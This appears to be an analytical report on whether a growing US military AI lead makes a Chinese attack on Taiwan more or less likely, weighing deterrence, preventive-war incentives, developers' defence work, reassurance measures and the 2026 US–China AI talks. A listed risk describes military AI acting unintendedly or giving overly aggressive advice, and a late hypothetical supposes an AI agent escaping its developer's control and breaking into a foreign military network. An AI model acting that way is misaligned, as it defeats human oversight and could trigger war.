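In one version, China's chance of winning is 0.5 today, and a growing American lead will cut it to 0.3. An attack is worth −10 to China now and −30 later, so China does not attack at either time. Although the expected fall is large, it gives China no reason to attack first, because attacking now is already worse than not attacking. The lead only strengthens deterrence.

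Suppose China's chance of success is 0.7 today and will fall to 0.5. An attack is worth +10 now and −10 later, so China attacks now. This is the war critics fear, and it fits the usual idea of a closing window. But the United States was already failing to deter China before the lead began to grow. If China had instead expected its chance to rise to 0.8, it would have waited and then attacked for a gain of 20, so in that comparison the American lead made the war come earlier.

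The date of a war still matters a great deal, because a war that China puts off for ten years may never happen. A new leader may want something else, or the two sides may reach a settlement. But if the American improvement had arrived without warning, China's chance would have dropped to 0.5 before it could act, and there would have been no war.

In a third version, the chance is again 0.5, so an attack is worth −10. But Chinese leaders now expect waiting to be worth −25, perhaps because they think Taiwan will separate permanently or that Washington will use its lead to coerce them. They attack because −10 is better than −25, even though they expect the war to leave them worse off than they are today. The example assumes the value of waiting, whereas Fearon's model derives it from the bargain that the rising side will offer.

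A stronger American position today could still deter China in the third version. When the expected loss from waiting is 25, attacking is better only if China's chance of winning is above 0.35. At 0.3, an attack is worth −30, so China waits. Each percentage point that a lead takes off China's present chance of winning makes an attack worth 1 less, while each point that it adds to the expected loss from waiting makes waiting worth 1 less. A lead that reduces the chance by ten percentage points but adds 15 to the expected loss from waiting therefore does more to provoke than to deter.

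Paparo drew a similar distinction. According to Altman, he said China had long prepared for a "war of necessity" and now wants to be ready for a "war of choice". The attack at 0.7 is a war of choice because attacking is worthwhile in itself, while the attack at 0.5 is a war of necessity, fought because waiting looks worse. Overmatch is a good way to deter a war of choice, but it deters a war of necessity only if it is much greater, or if Washington can make waiting less painful for Beijing.

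US intelligence agencies judge that Chinese officials see a high risk of failure in an invasion, which suggests that China puts its chance of success nearer to 0.5 than to 0.7. If so, the critics' case depends on how much China would lose by waiting. Much of that loss is political, since Beijing has feared Taiwan's permanent separation most in past crises. American AI would make waiting worse for China mainly by making Taiwan feel safe enough to separate, or by threatening China's nuclear forces.

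China also has options that risk less than an invasion. Ferguson describes one from the researcher Eyck Freymann, in which Beijing could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and challenge the United States to resist. Suppose this had an even chance of success, and China would gain 40 if it succeeded but lose 10 either way by trying. It would be worth +10, even though an invasion at the same odds would be worth −10. Better American targeting would hardly change those odds, because the outcome would depend on whether Washington was willing to fire on customs ships. Paparo concedes that China is always "testing the gray zone", meaning coercion short of war. A lead that prevents an invasion may push an impatient Beijing towards such moves.

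### Widening and narrowing leads

The table shows four cases based on the same numbers. A "large" lead here means one that makes attacking today a losing choice for China. That depends on the whole military balance, so the United States could have far better software and still have only a small lead if it had too few ships and missiles near Taiwan. All four cases assume that China loses nothing by waiting.

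| US lead | China's chance, now and later | Value of attacking now | Value of attacking later | Who has a reason to hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and widening | 0.5, then 0.3 | −10 | −30 | Nobody |
| Small and widening | 0.7, then 0.5 | +10 | −10 | China |
| Large and narrowing | 0.5, then 0.7 | −10 | +10 | The United States |
| Small and narrowing | 0.7, then 0.8 | +10 | +20 | The United States |

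Hegseth and Anthropic want a large and widening lead, which is the safest of the four combinations as long as China loses little by waiting. But the evidence on fielded systems suggests that the US lead is small and narrowing. To make it large and widening, the United States would have to pass through a period in which its lead was small and widening, when China would have the strongest reason to attack. That period would be much less dangerous if submarines, geography and the difficulty of a landing already kept China's chance of success below 0.6.

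The war with Iran may have made such a passage riskier. Ferguson describes news reports that credited AI with helping US forces strike more than 2,000 targets in four days. He thinks the reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance but almost certainly frighten America's rivals anyway. AI did not stop Iran from closing the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drone strikes, and the rapid bombing used up weapons that will take many months to replace. If he is right, the war made the United States look weaker now and likely to be stronger later, which favours an early attack.

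Paparo disagrees about the present. He told the forum that anti-ship missiles are the most important weapons for a war over Taiwan, and that US forces had kept most of theirs. Altman notes signs that US forces fired some anti-ship missiles at Iran, though apparently not many. Paparo acknowledged that his command also needs other weapons, including Patriot interceptors and long-range strike missiles.

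When the American lead narrows, China gains by waiting, and the United States becomes the side with a motive for a preventive attack. Ye (2024) applies the theory to this case in a student paper, *On War*. The stronger side in an AI race has a reason to weaken its rival early, and Ye interprets the Biden administration's chip controls as an attempt to do that without fighting. The paper offers little evidence about American motives, but its logic is standard, with the stronger state as the one in decline.

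An American attack on China for this reason is very unlikely. Washington considered attacking the Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes when both countries were far weaker than China is now, and decided against it both times. The United States is more likely to tighten chip controls, speed up arms sales, and demand concessions while it still has an advantage. Anthropic writes that 2026 may prove to be America's "breakaway opportunity" and that the chance to lock in a lead may not last. This is a closing-window argument, though Anthropic uses it to support export controls and not war.

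Such measures can bring back the danger they are meant to avoid, because they make waiting worse for China. The American oil embargo did this to Japan in 1941, when Japan already expected to fall behind at sea. Chip controls are far less damaging than an oil embargo, and China can replace some of what it loses. Ferguson also thinks Xi could reasonably suspect the United States of planning to strike before China finishes its build-up. If Xi came to believe that, he would have a motive for a preemptive attack even though the long-run trend favoured him.

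Letting the US lead narrow to keep the peace has another drawback. In the third row of the table, China holds back today because an attack would fail, but it can expect one to succeed later, so its restraint lasts only until the balance has shifted.

### Six ways AI could lead to war

Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, consider a wider range of dangers in an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, "Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't". A summary from RAND lists the six:

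- AI gives a state a large military or economic advantage, and its leaders see a new opportunity for aggression.
- Leaders fear that a rival will gain such an advantage, and they attack to prevent it.
- AI reduces the human and material cost of war, so starting one seems easier.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to direct public anger abroad.
- A military AI system does something that nobody intended, which starts or worsens a crisis.
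- AI tools give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

An American lead affects several of these factors at once. It could deny China an opportunity for aggression while making a preventive attack more tempting. A lower cost of war could also weaken deterrence, even if the odds of victory stayed the same. If drones reduced the cost of war from 60 to 45 in the worked example, China would gain by attacking whenever its chance of winning was above 0.45.

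The four researchers think none of the six is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management arrangements reduce the risk further. In the worked example, if nuclear danger raised China's losses from war from 60 to 90, China would need a chance of winning above 0.9 to attack, or above 0.65 if it would lose 25 by waiting.

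These restraints help explain why so many earlier windows closed without a war. Their effect on a war over Taiwan is harder to judge. Human oversight of AI does not stop leaders from choosing war, and nuclear weapons deter China less if China believes it cares more about the island than Washington does. AI could also make leaders bolder in a crisis without directly triggering a war.

### What this means for AI developers

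Some people object to AI companies' work for the US military for reasons unrelated to China's reaction. A critic in Current Affairs accuses Amodei of handing a terrible power to "the world's most lethal military machine" and of dividing the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies. The objection that military work could provoke a preventive attack is narrower, and it depends on how much one company adds to the size, speed or visibility of the shift in power.

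A single company probably adds little to the size of the US lead. Amodei described Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon as a two-year agreement to prototype advanced AI for national security. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks. The relationship broke down when Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the company sued over the supply-chain designation that followed.

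The Pentagon has other suppliers, so if one company leaves, US forces lose only the difference between its model and the next best one, for as long as that difference lasts. Suppose commercial AI would reduce China's chance of taking Taiwan by ten percentage points, and one company's withdrawal would shrink that reduction to nine. The value of an attack to China would rise by 1, on a scale where war counts as a loss of 60. That could change China's decision only if its government were already almost indifferent between attacking and not attacking.

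Technical limits reduce the contribution further. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access to the company's models only through the cloud, so US forces cannot build them into weapons or sensors. Cloud models can help officers at headquarters plan, but they will not guide a drone through jamming in the Taiwan Strait.

Cyber operations are different because the model itself can be the new capability. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted to Mythos Preview by writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. The company that built the model had shared it with selected partners to help them fix their software, and refusing military contracts would not have prevented the shock. Even without such contracts, general-purpose models could also bring about the hypothetical speedup in military science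 that OpenAI's paper describes. A developer that turns down defence work but keeps building stronger models may therefore not reduce Beijing's largest worry.

Developers have more influence over speed. Hegseth's strategy for the Department of War sets a thirty-day deadline for adopting new models, which a company's engineers could help US forces meet. Faster delivery strengthens China's motive to attack by making its loss of power steeper, but it also shortens the period between announcement and fielding, when an attack is most tempting. If a company quietly delivers working software in a month, China has almost no time to act on the news, though a steady run of such deliveries would lead Beijing to expect more.

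A single developer may matter most by making the US lead more visible. Anthropic publicly urges the United States and its allies to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" over China, and Ferguson writes that the company "leaves no doubt as to its intentions". The Chinese military researchers described by Patell and Guest treated a private laboratory's abilities as part of American state power. Such readers could see a company's forecast of lasting American superiority as government policy, and that forecast could do more to make Beijing expect decline than the company's work for the Pentagon.

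Katzke and Futerman point out that companies promising a decisive advantage also face a dilemma. If China could still deter a United States that had superintelligence, the advantage would not be decisive. If it could not, China would have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeded. Claims about future dominance are therefore either exaggerated or provocative. Deterrence does not need them, because it depends on evidence that US forces could defeat an attack today.

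If every American developer refused military work while China carried on, China's chance of taking Taiwan would probably rise. It would then have less reason to attack early and more reason to attack later, as in the third row of the table. Paparo thinks the United States can do very little to slow China's build-up, and Anthropic reports that China's armed forces are already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate uncrewed vehicles and support cyber attacks. Aaron Estes, a former US defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage passes to whoever deploys them faster.

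One company's refusal to take part would do little to weaken deterrence or to make China feel less threatened. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, called the Pentagon's treatment of companies like Anthropic "a strategic gift to Beijing", but the benefit to China is small if other American companies can supply nearly the same thing. For the same reason, a developer that takes part cannot claim much credit for deterring China.

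The objection is stronger against particular projects than against military work in general. Software that finds landing ships reduces China's chance of taking Taiwan, while software that tracks mobile nuclear missile launchers does much less to stop a landing and makes China expect to be worse off if it waits. A developer worried about provoking an attack could accept the first kind of work and refuse the second. But Hegseth has ordered the Department of War to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, and a company that signs them gives up most of its say over which kind of work its models do.

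## How a leading state can lower the incentive to attack first

A government that leads in military AI has much more influence over its rival's decision than any one of its suppliers does. In the worked example, taking Taiwan is worth 100 to Chinese leaders and the harm they suffer from war is 60. They attack if 100 times their chance of winning, minus 60, is greater than the value of waiting. Washington can try to lower that chance, increase the harm from war, raise the value of waiting, or change how steeply China expects its chance of winning to fall. Many measures that improve one of these make another worse.

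### Pace and announcement

If the US fields military AI gradually, China expects to lose less power in any one year. In Fearon's model, this often keeps the peace, but it can fail if the rising side, here the US, has little to concede. Slow delivery also leaves Taiwan with weaker defences for longer.

A state that fields a weapon before announcing it removes the dangerous interval between announcement and delivery. Washington could hardly do this with the $54.6 billion it wants for autonomous warfare, since Congress has to approve the money in public. A software update for drones already in service is easier to keep secret. But a rival that has been surprised once will suspect that other programmes exist, and Debs and Monteiro showed how such suspicion can lead a state to attack without firm evidence.

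Keeping a weapon secret permanently avoids alarming China, but a weapon China doesn't know about cannot deter it. Suppose Chinese leaders think their chance of winning is 0.65, but secret American software has cut it to 0.5. They attack because they calculate an expected value of 5, when the true expected value is −10. The software then helps US forces fight a war that a public demonstration might have prevented. Many cyber weapons have this drawback because demonstrating them would make them ineffective.

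Washington could also make more modest claims about its military AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller advises a government that is ahead in the race to AGI not to oversell AGI's military potential to an insecure rival. He admits that US officials have little influence over such claims compared with companies that want to attract investment. For conventional systems, the best course is probably to show what US forces can already do around Taiwan and say little about the dominance they hope to have in 2030, which is the opposite of what Hegseth's January strategy does.

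### Weapons that defend Taiwan without threatening China

Some weapons make it harder for China to land an army in Taiwan without adding much to its other fears. Mines on the floor of the Taiwan Strait, for example, cannot reach China's missile silos. Fearon expects AI to favour defence, partly because he thinks it could produce much more sophisticated mines that a defender can readily control.

He also thinks the United States and its partners could protect their conventional missiles in the western Pacific the way nuclear powers protect their deterrents, by putting them on submarines, bombers and mobile launchers. China would then gain less by striking American bases in the first hour of a war, and US commanders would feel less pressure to fire their missiles before losing them.

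Defensive and offensive capabilities can never be separated completely. Satellites that track ships can also look for missile trucks, and some missiles that can sink a ship in port can also hit targets on land. Even a purely defensive weapon does nothing to calm Beijing's fear that a safer Taiwan will break away for good.

Patell and Guest consider weapons with built-in limits. A geofenced missile would disable itself on entering a forbidden area, such as Chinese airspace, even if its target was within range. An "active shield", which Eric Drexler described in 1987, would fire only in response to an attack. The geofence is simpler, because the missile only has to determine its location. An active shield has to detect whether an attack has begun, but its owner might fake an attack to use it first, and an enemy might hide a real one to stop it from firing.

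Neither would reassure Beijing unless China could check that the limit existed, that US forces could not remove it, and that they had few similar weapons without such a limit. Software limits are difficult to verify because an update can delete a geofence without changing the outside of the missile.

### Whether an observer can tell what AI is for

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine the related problem of distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian versions look alike and it is used throughout the economy. Inspectors who saw enough to verify a limit would therefore also see military and commercial secrets. Nuclear inspections are easier to accept because a power plant reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces.

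AI will probably make military and civilian systems even harder to tell apart. An autonomous warship needs no crew quarters, so a cargo ship fitted with missile launchers could look like an ordinary cargo ship. Vaynman and Volpe think armed forces could convert some civilian systems to military use in hours instead of months.

Governments can make military technology easier to distinguish from civilian technology. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, the missiles were in hardened underground silos at remote sites while the space rockets stayed above ground, so observers could tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" with common rules for military systems. Members might have to give those systems digital watermarks, special chips,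 separate networks, or decision processes that an auditor can follow. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, such as winning government contracts and staying in profitable markets.

Even if the cartel worked perfectly, China would learn only that a piece of software was military, because a program for finding landing ships and one for finding nuclear launchers could carry the same watermark. The scheme addresses a different fear, that any American data centre or delivery drone might be a weapon in disguise.

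A cartel also depends on rough equality between its members. Vaynman and Volpe write that states will be tempted to cheat if one of them can keep a secret advantage for long or gain a great deal from it. A cartel would therefore be hardest to set up when the American lead is large and growing, which is the situation that worries the critics.

### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller groups the ways to avert an attack on a country's AI development into three approaches. He is writing about attacks on data centres, chip plants, models and researchers, but each approach has a counterpart in the defence of Taiwan.

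| Approach | Effect on the attacker's calculation | Protecting AI development | Defending Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt (denial) | Lower chance of success | Hardened, hidden and duplicated facilities | Mines, anti-ship missiles, mobile launchers |
| Threaten and respond (punishment) | Higher cost of attacking | Retaliation against an identified attacker | Sanctions, strikes on the mainland, risk of nuclear war |
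| Reassure and reward | Higher value of waiting | Shared technology, openness about projects | Limits on US policy towards the island, trade |

Denial carries over best to stopping a Chinese invasion, because the fleet would have to cross a known stretch of water and land on a limited number of beaches. An AI industry is harder to defend, since it has so many weak points that a defender can protect most of them and still leave the attacker an easy target. The preemptive half of the approach, which means destroying an enemy's weapons before it can use them, does not carry over, because an American strike on Chinese landing ships would start the war that Washington wants to avoid.

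An invasion of Taiwan is in one way easier to deter with threats of punishment than sabotage is, because saboteurs may hope to stay anonymous but nobody could hide an invasion. Blockades and customs inspections are harder to deter than an invasion. Mueller warns that a government that draws an explicit red line shows its opponent how far it can safely go. Preparing to punish China by bombing the mainland also requires the weapons that Beijing fears most, so it makes attacking look worse to Beijing but makes waiting look worse too.

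Mueller treats reassurance as part of deterrence, because a state chooses between attacking and not attacking, and another state can make either option more or less attractive. He cites Japan in 1941 as a state that desperation drove into a disastrous war. He cautions that reputations change slowly and that rivals believe actions over words, and he says rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well. He thinks reassurance is currently more promising with other countries than with China.

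The approaches can also conflict. A country cannot protect its AI industry as fully as possible while also leaving it vulnerable in order to reassure a rival. Openness reduces suspicion but may help an attacker. Mueller therefore favours measures that threaten nobody, such as duplicating important facilities and getting better at identifying the source of a cyberattack.

### How a stronger state could promise restraint

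Patell and Guest make the most detailed attempt to describe what reassurance would involve. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, which they call "trampling", even if it could do so easily. They discuss a decisive strategic advantage rather than better drones, but smaller promises raise the same difficulties.

The first difficulty is the power shift problem. A penalty that would hurt the United States today may look small once AI has made the country far richer and stronger. The second is the type shift problem, which is that intentions can change. New officials may take over, or the same officials may want more once they can get it.

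Words alone prove little, so Patell and Guest look for costly signals, meaning actions whose cost makes a promise more believable or gives the government a reason to keep it. They distinguish four kinds by when the government pays and whether its later behaviour affects the price:

- **Tying hands.** The government pays only if it breaks its promise, for example by losing its reputation after a public pledge.
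- **Sunk costs.** It pays now, whatever it does later.
- **Instalment costs.** It pays in the future, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- **Reducible costs.** It pays now and recovers some or all of the money by keeping its promise.

Suppose dominating China would be worth 50 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. Giving up 10 now to show goodwill would not show China which kind of government it faces, because the aggressive one would also give up 10 to avoid an attack until it could gain 50. Giving up the 10 in instalments would fail for the same reason.

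A pledge restrains the aggressive government only if that government would lose at least 50 by breaking it, and the damage to its reputation is unlikely to be that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, especially if they gained from it. Other countries normally punish a country that breaks a promise by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation.

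Reducible costs look better because the United States could put down a large deposit that it would lose if it attacked. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if it attacked a rival. The parties would have to agree on a large enough deposit, and a much richer United States might be willing to lose it. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force, although the host could destroy them first. Patell and Guest accept that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

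The strongest option is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes it impossible or extremely difficult for the United States to trample on China, instead of merely leaving the United States worse off if it does. For example, the United States might build only AI systems that could not design certain weapons, or that would refuse to. Nobody yet knows how to make a model refuse reliably. China would also have to verify that the systems it knew about had the limit and that no secret ones existed. A limited system might still make scientific discoveries that lead to weapons, or help build a successor without the limit.

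Some weaker measures are available now. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Congress could demand a larger say over first strikes and covert operations, but it would need to draft the law carefully. One earlier bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might involve no troops and be over within days. Congress could also oversee secret weapons programmes more closely, but Beijing might infer from new rules for AI-derived weapons that such weapons were on their way.

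Patell and Guest hope that several such measures could work together, though none could alone. All are meant to make waiting safer for China's government, but none addresses Taiwan. Chinese leaders could fully believe that Washington would never try to overthrow them and still expect to lose the island.

### Why doubt makes a promise easier to believe

Promising restraint is hardest when the rival is certain that it will fall far behind. In the model Patell and Guest use, China compares what it would lose in a preventive war with what it would lose if the United States dominated it. If it would lose 30 units in the war and 100 under domination, China fights only if it thinks the probability of domination is above 30 per cent.

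Suppose Chinese leaders are sure that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and think there is a 70 per cent chance that it would abuse that power. American promises would have to lower that chance to 30 per cent. Now suppose the leaders see only an 80 per cent chance that AI can give anyone such power and, if it can, a 70 per cent chance that the United States will get it. The overall probability of domination is then 39 per cent, and promises can bring it down to the same 30 per cent by lowering the chance of abuse to about 53 per cent.

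China might also expect any American dominance to be temporary, in which case a promise would need to last only until China caught up. Patell and Guest consider doubts about lasting dominance realistic. American companies reduce these doubts when they forecast that dominance will last, so Washington has to provide more reassurance.

### Resilience, with and without mutual pledges

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, the reverse of the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Washington would also collect more intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make American society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He calls the combination "Resilient Equilibrium". The pledge would help most by easing any suspicion Xi has that the United States plans to strike first.

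The proposal rests on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. If he is right, neither government will face a single moment when it must act or lose permanently. He writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. But he accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. US investment meant to avoid falling behind may also look to Beijing like an attempt to pull further ahead.

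A RAND proposal relies less on Chinese cooperation. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their priority is to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

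Both plans reduce what an attacker could gain by hitting American AI. Mazarr's pledges are also meant to make waiting more attractive, which *AGI Rideout* leaves mostly to other policies. Washington could carry out much of the RAND strategy on its own, but Beijing might see the new countermeasures as another part of a growing American lead.

Neither plan removes China's reasons for wanting Taiwan. A resilient American AI industry would also need chips from outside the island, but building the factories to make them may lead Beijing to want to act before they open.

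### Assurances about Taiwan

The most relevant assurance for Beijing is that a stronger United States will not help Taiwan separate permanently. Washington could repeat that it does not support independence, rule out a new defence treaty or permanent bases on the island, and say it would accept any settlement Beijing and Taipei reached peacefully. It could make these assurances conditional on China not using force.

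In the version of the worked example in which China attacks out of desperation, its chance of winning is 0.5, an attack is worth −10 and waiting is worth −25. To prevent the war, an assurance would have to raise the value of waiting above −10. If new anti-ship missiles cut China's chance of winning to 0.45, an attack would be worth −15, and the assurance would only have to raise the value of waiting above that. The two measures support each other unless the missiles themselves make Beijing more afraid of separation.

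Fravel judges that American statements helped calm the crises of 1999 and 2002. But Beijing has reasons to doubt long-term promises. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the United States said it intended to gradually reduce its arms sales to Taiwan, but in 1992 President Bush approved the F-16 sale. Washington had tied the reduction to China's peaceful intentions, but to Beijing the sale looked like a broken promise. This is an example of the type shift problem that doesn't involve AI. Washington also can't promise what Taiwan will do, because Taiwan's voters choose their own government.

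Many Americans would object that such assurances reward threats and look weak. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection by arguing that restraint serves American interests, because a war with a near-equal would badly damage the United States even if it won. They note that during the Cold War Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war. They also follow Schelling in treating restraint as half of deterrence, since a threat to punish an attack works only if the other side believes it will be spared if it does not attack.

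That answers the objection that assurances are too generous better than the objection that they signal weakness. China's estimate of its chances of winning depends partly on whether it thinks Americans would fight. If an assurance raised the value of waiting by 10, but also persuaded Beijing that Washington had lost interest and so raised its estimated chance of winning by 15 percentage points, the assurance would make war more likely. Beijing could also treat one concession as a reason to demand another, and Patell and Guest list how to keep such demands reasonable as an open question. Washington can reduce both risks by visibly strengthening the forces that would stop a landing while it gives assurances, and by withdrawing the assurances if China uses force.

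### What the US–China talks on AI produced in 2026

The two governments began talking about AI in 2026, but mostly about accidents and misuse. When the presidents met in Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

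China's commerce ministry said the round of trade consultations included the first dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). A few days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to the United States, the two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue, with another round in November, and to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

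Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before their release and how to keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

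After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The pledge could reduce the risk that a machine starts or worsens a crisis, but it doesn't limit the size or speed of an American lead. Neither side can easily check whether the other is keeping it, since even a person who approves every target in two seconds would count as involved.

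If an American AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a Chinese military network, a quick warning through an incident channel could keep Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. This would weaken a motive for preemption during a crisis, but not the preventive motive that builds up over years.

The larger dispute over technology continues. The same day in Shenzhen, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The meeting was warm but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the détente. Those curbs have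 a more direct effect on what China expects to lose by waiting than anything the two governments have agreed on AI.
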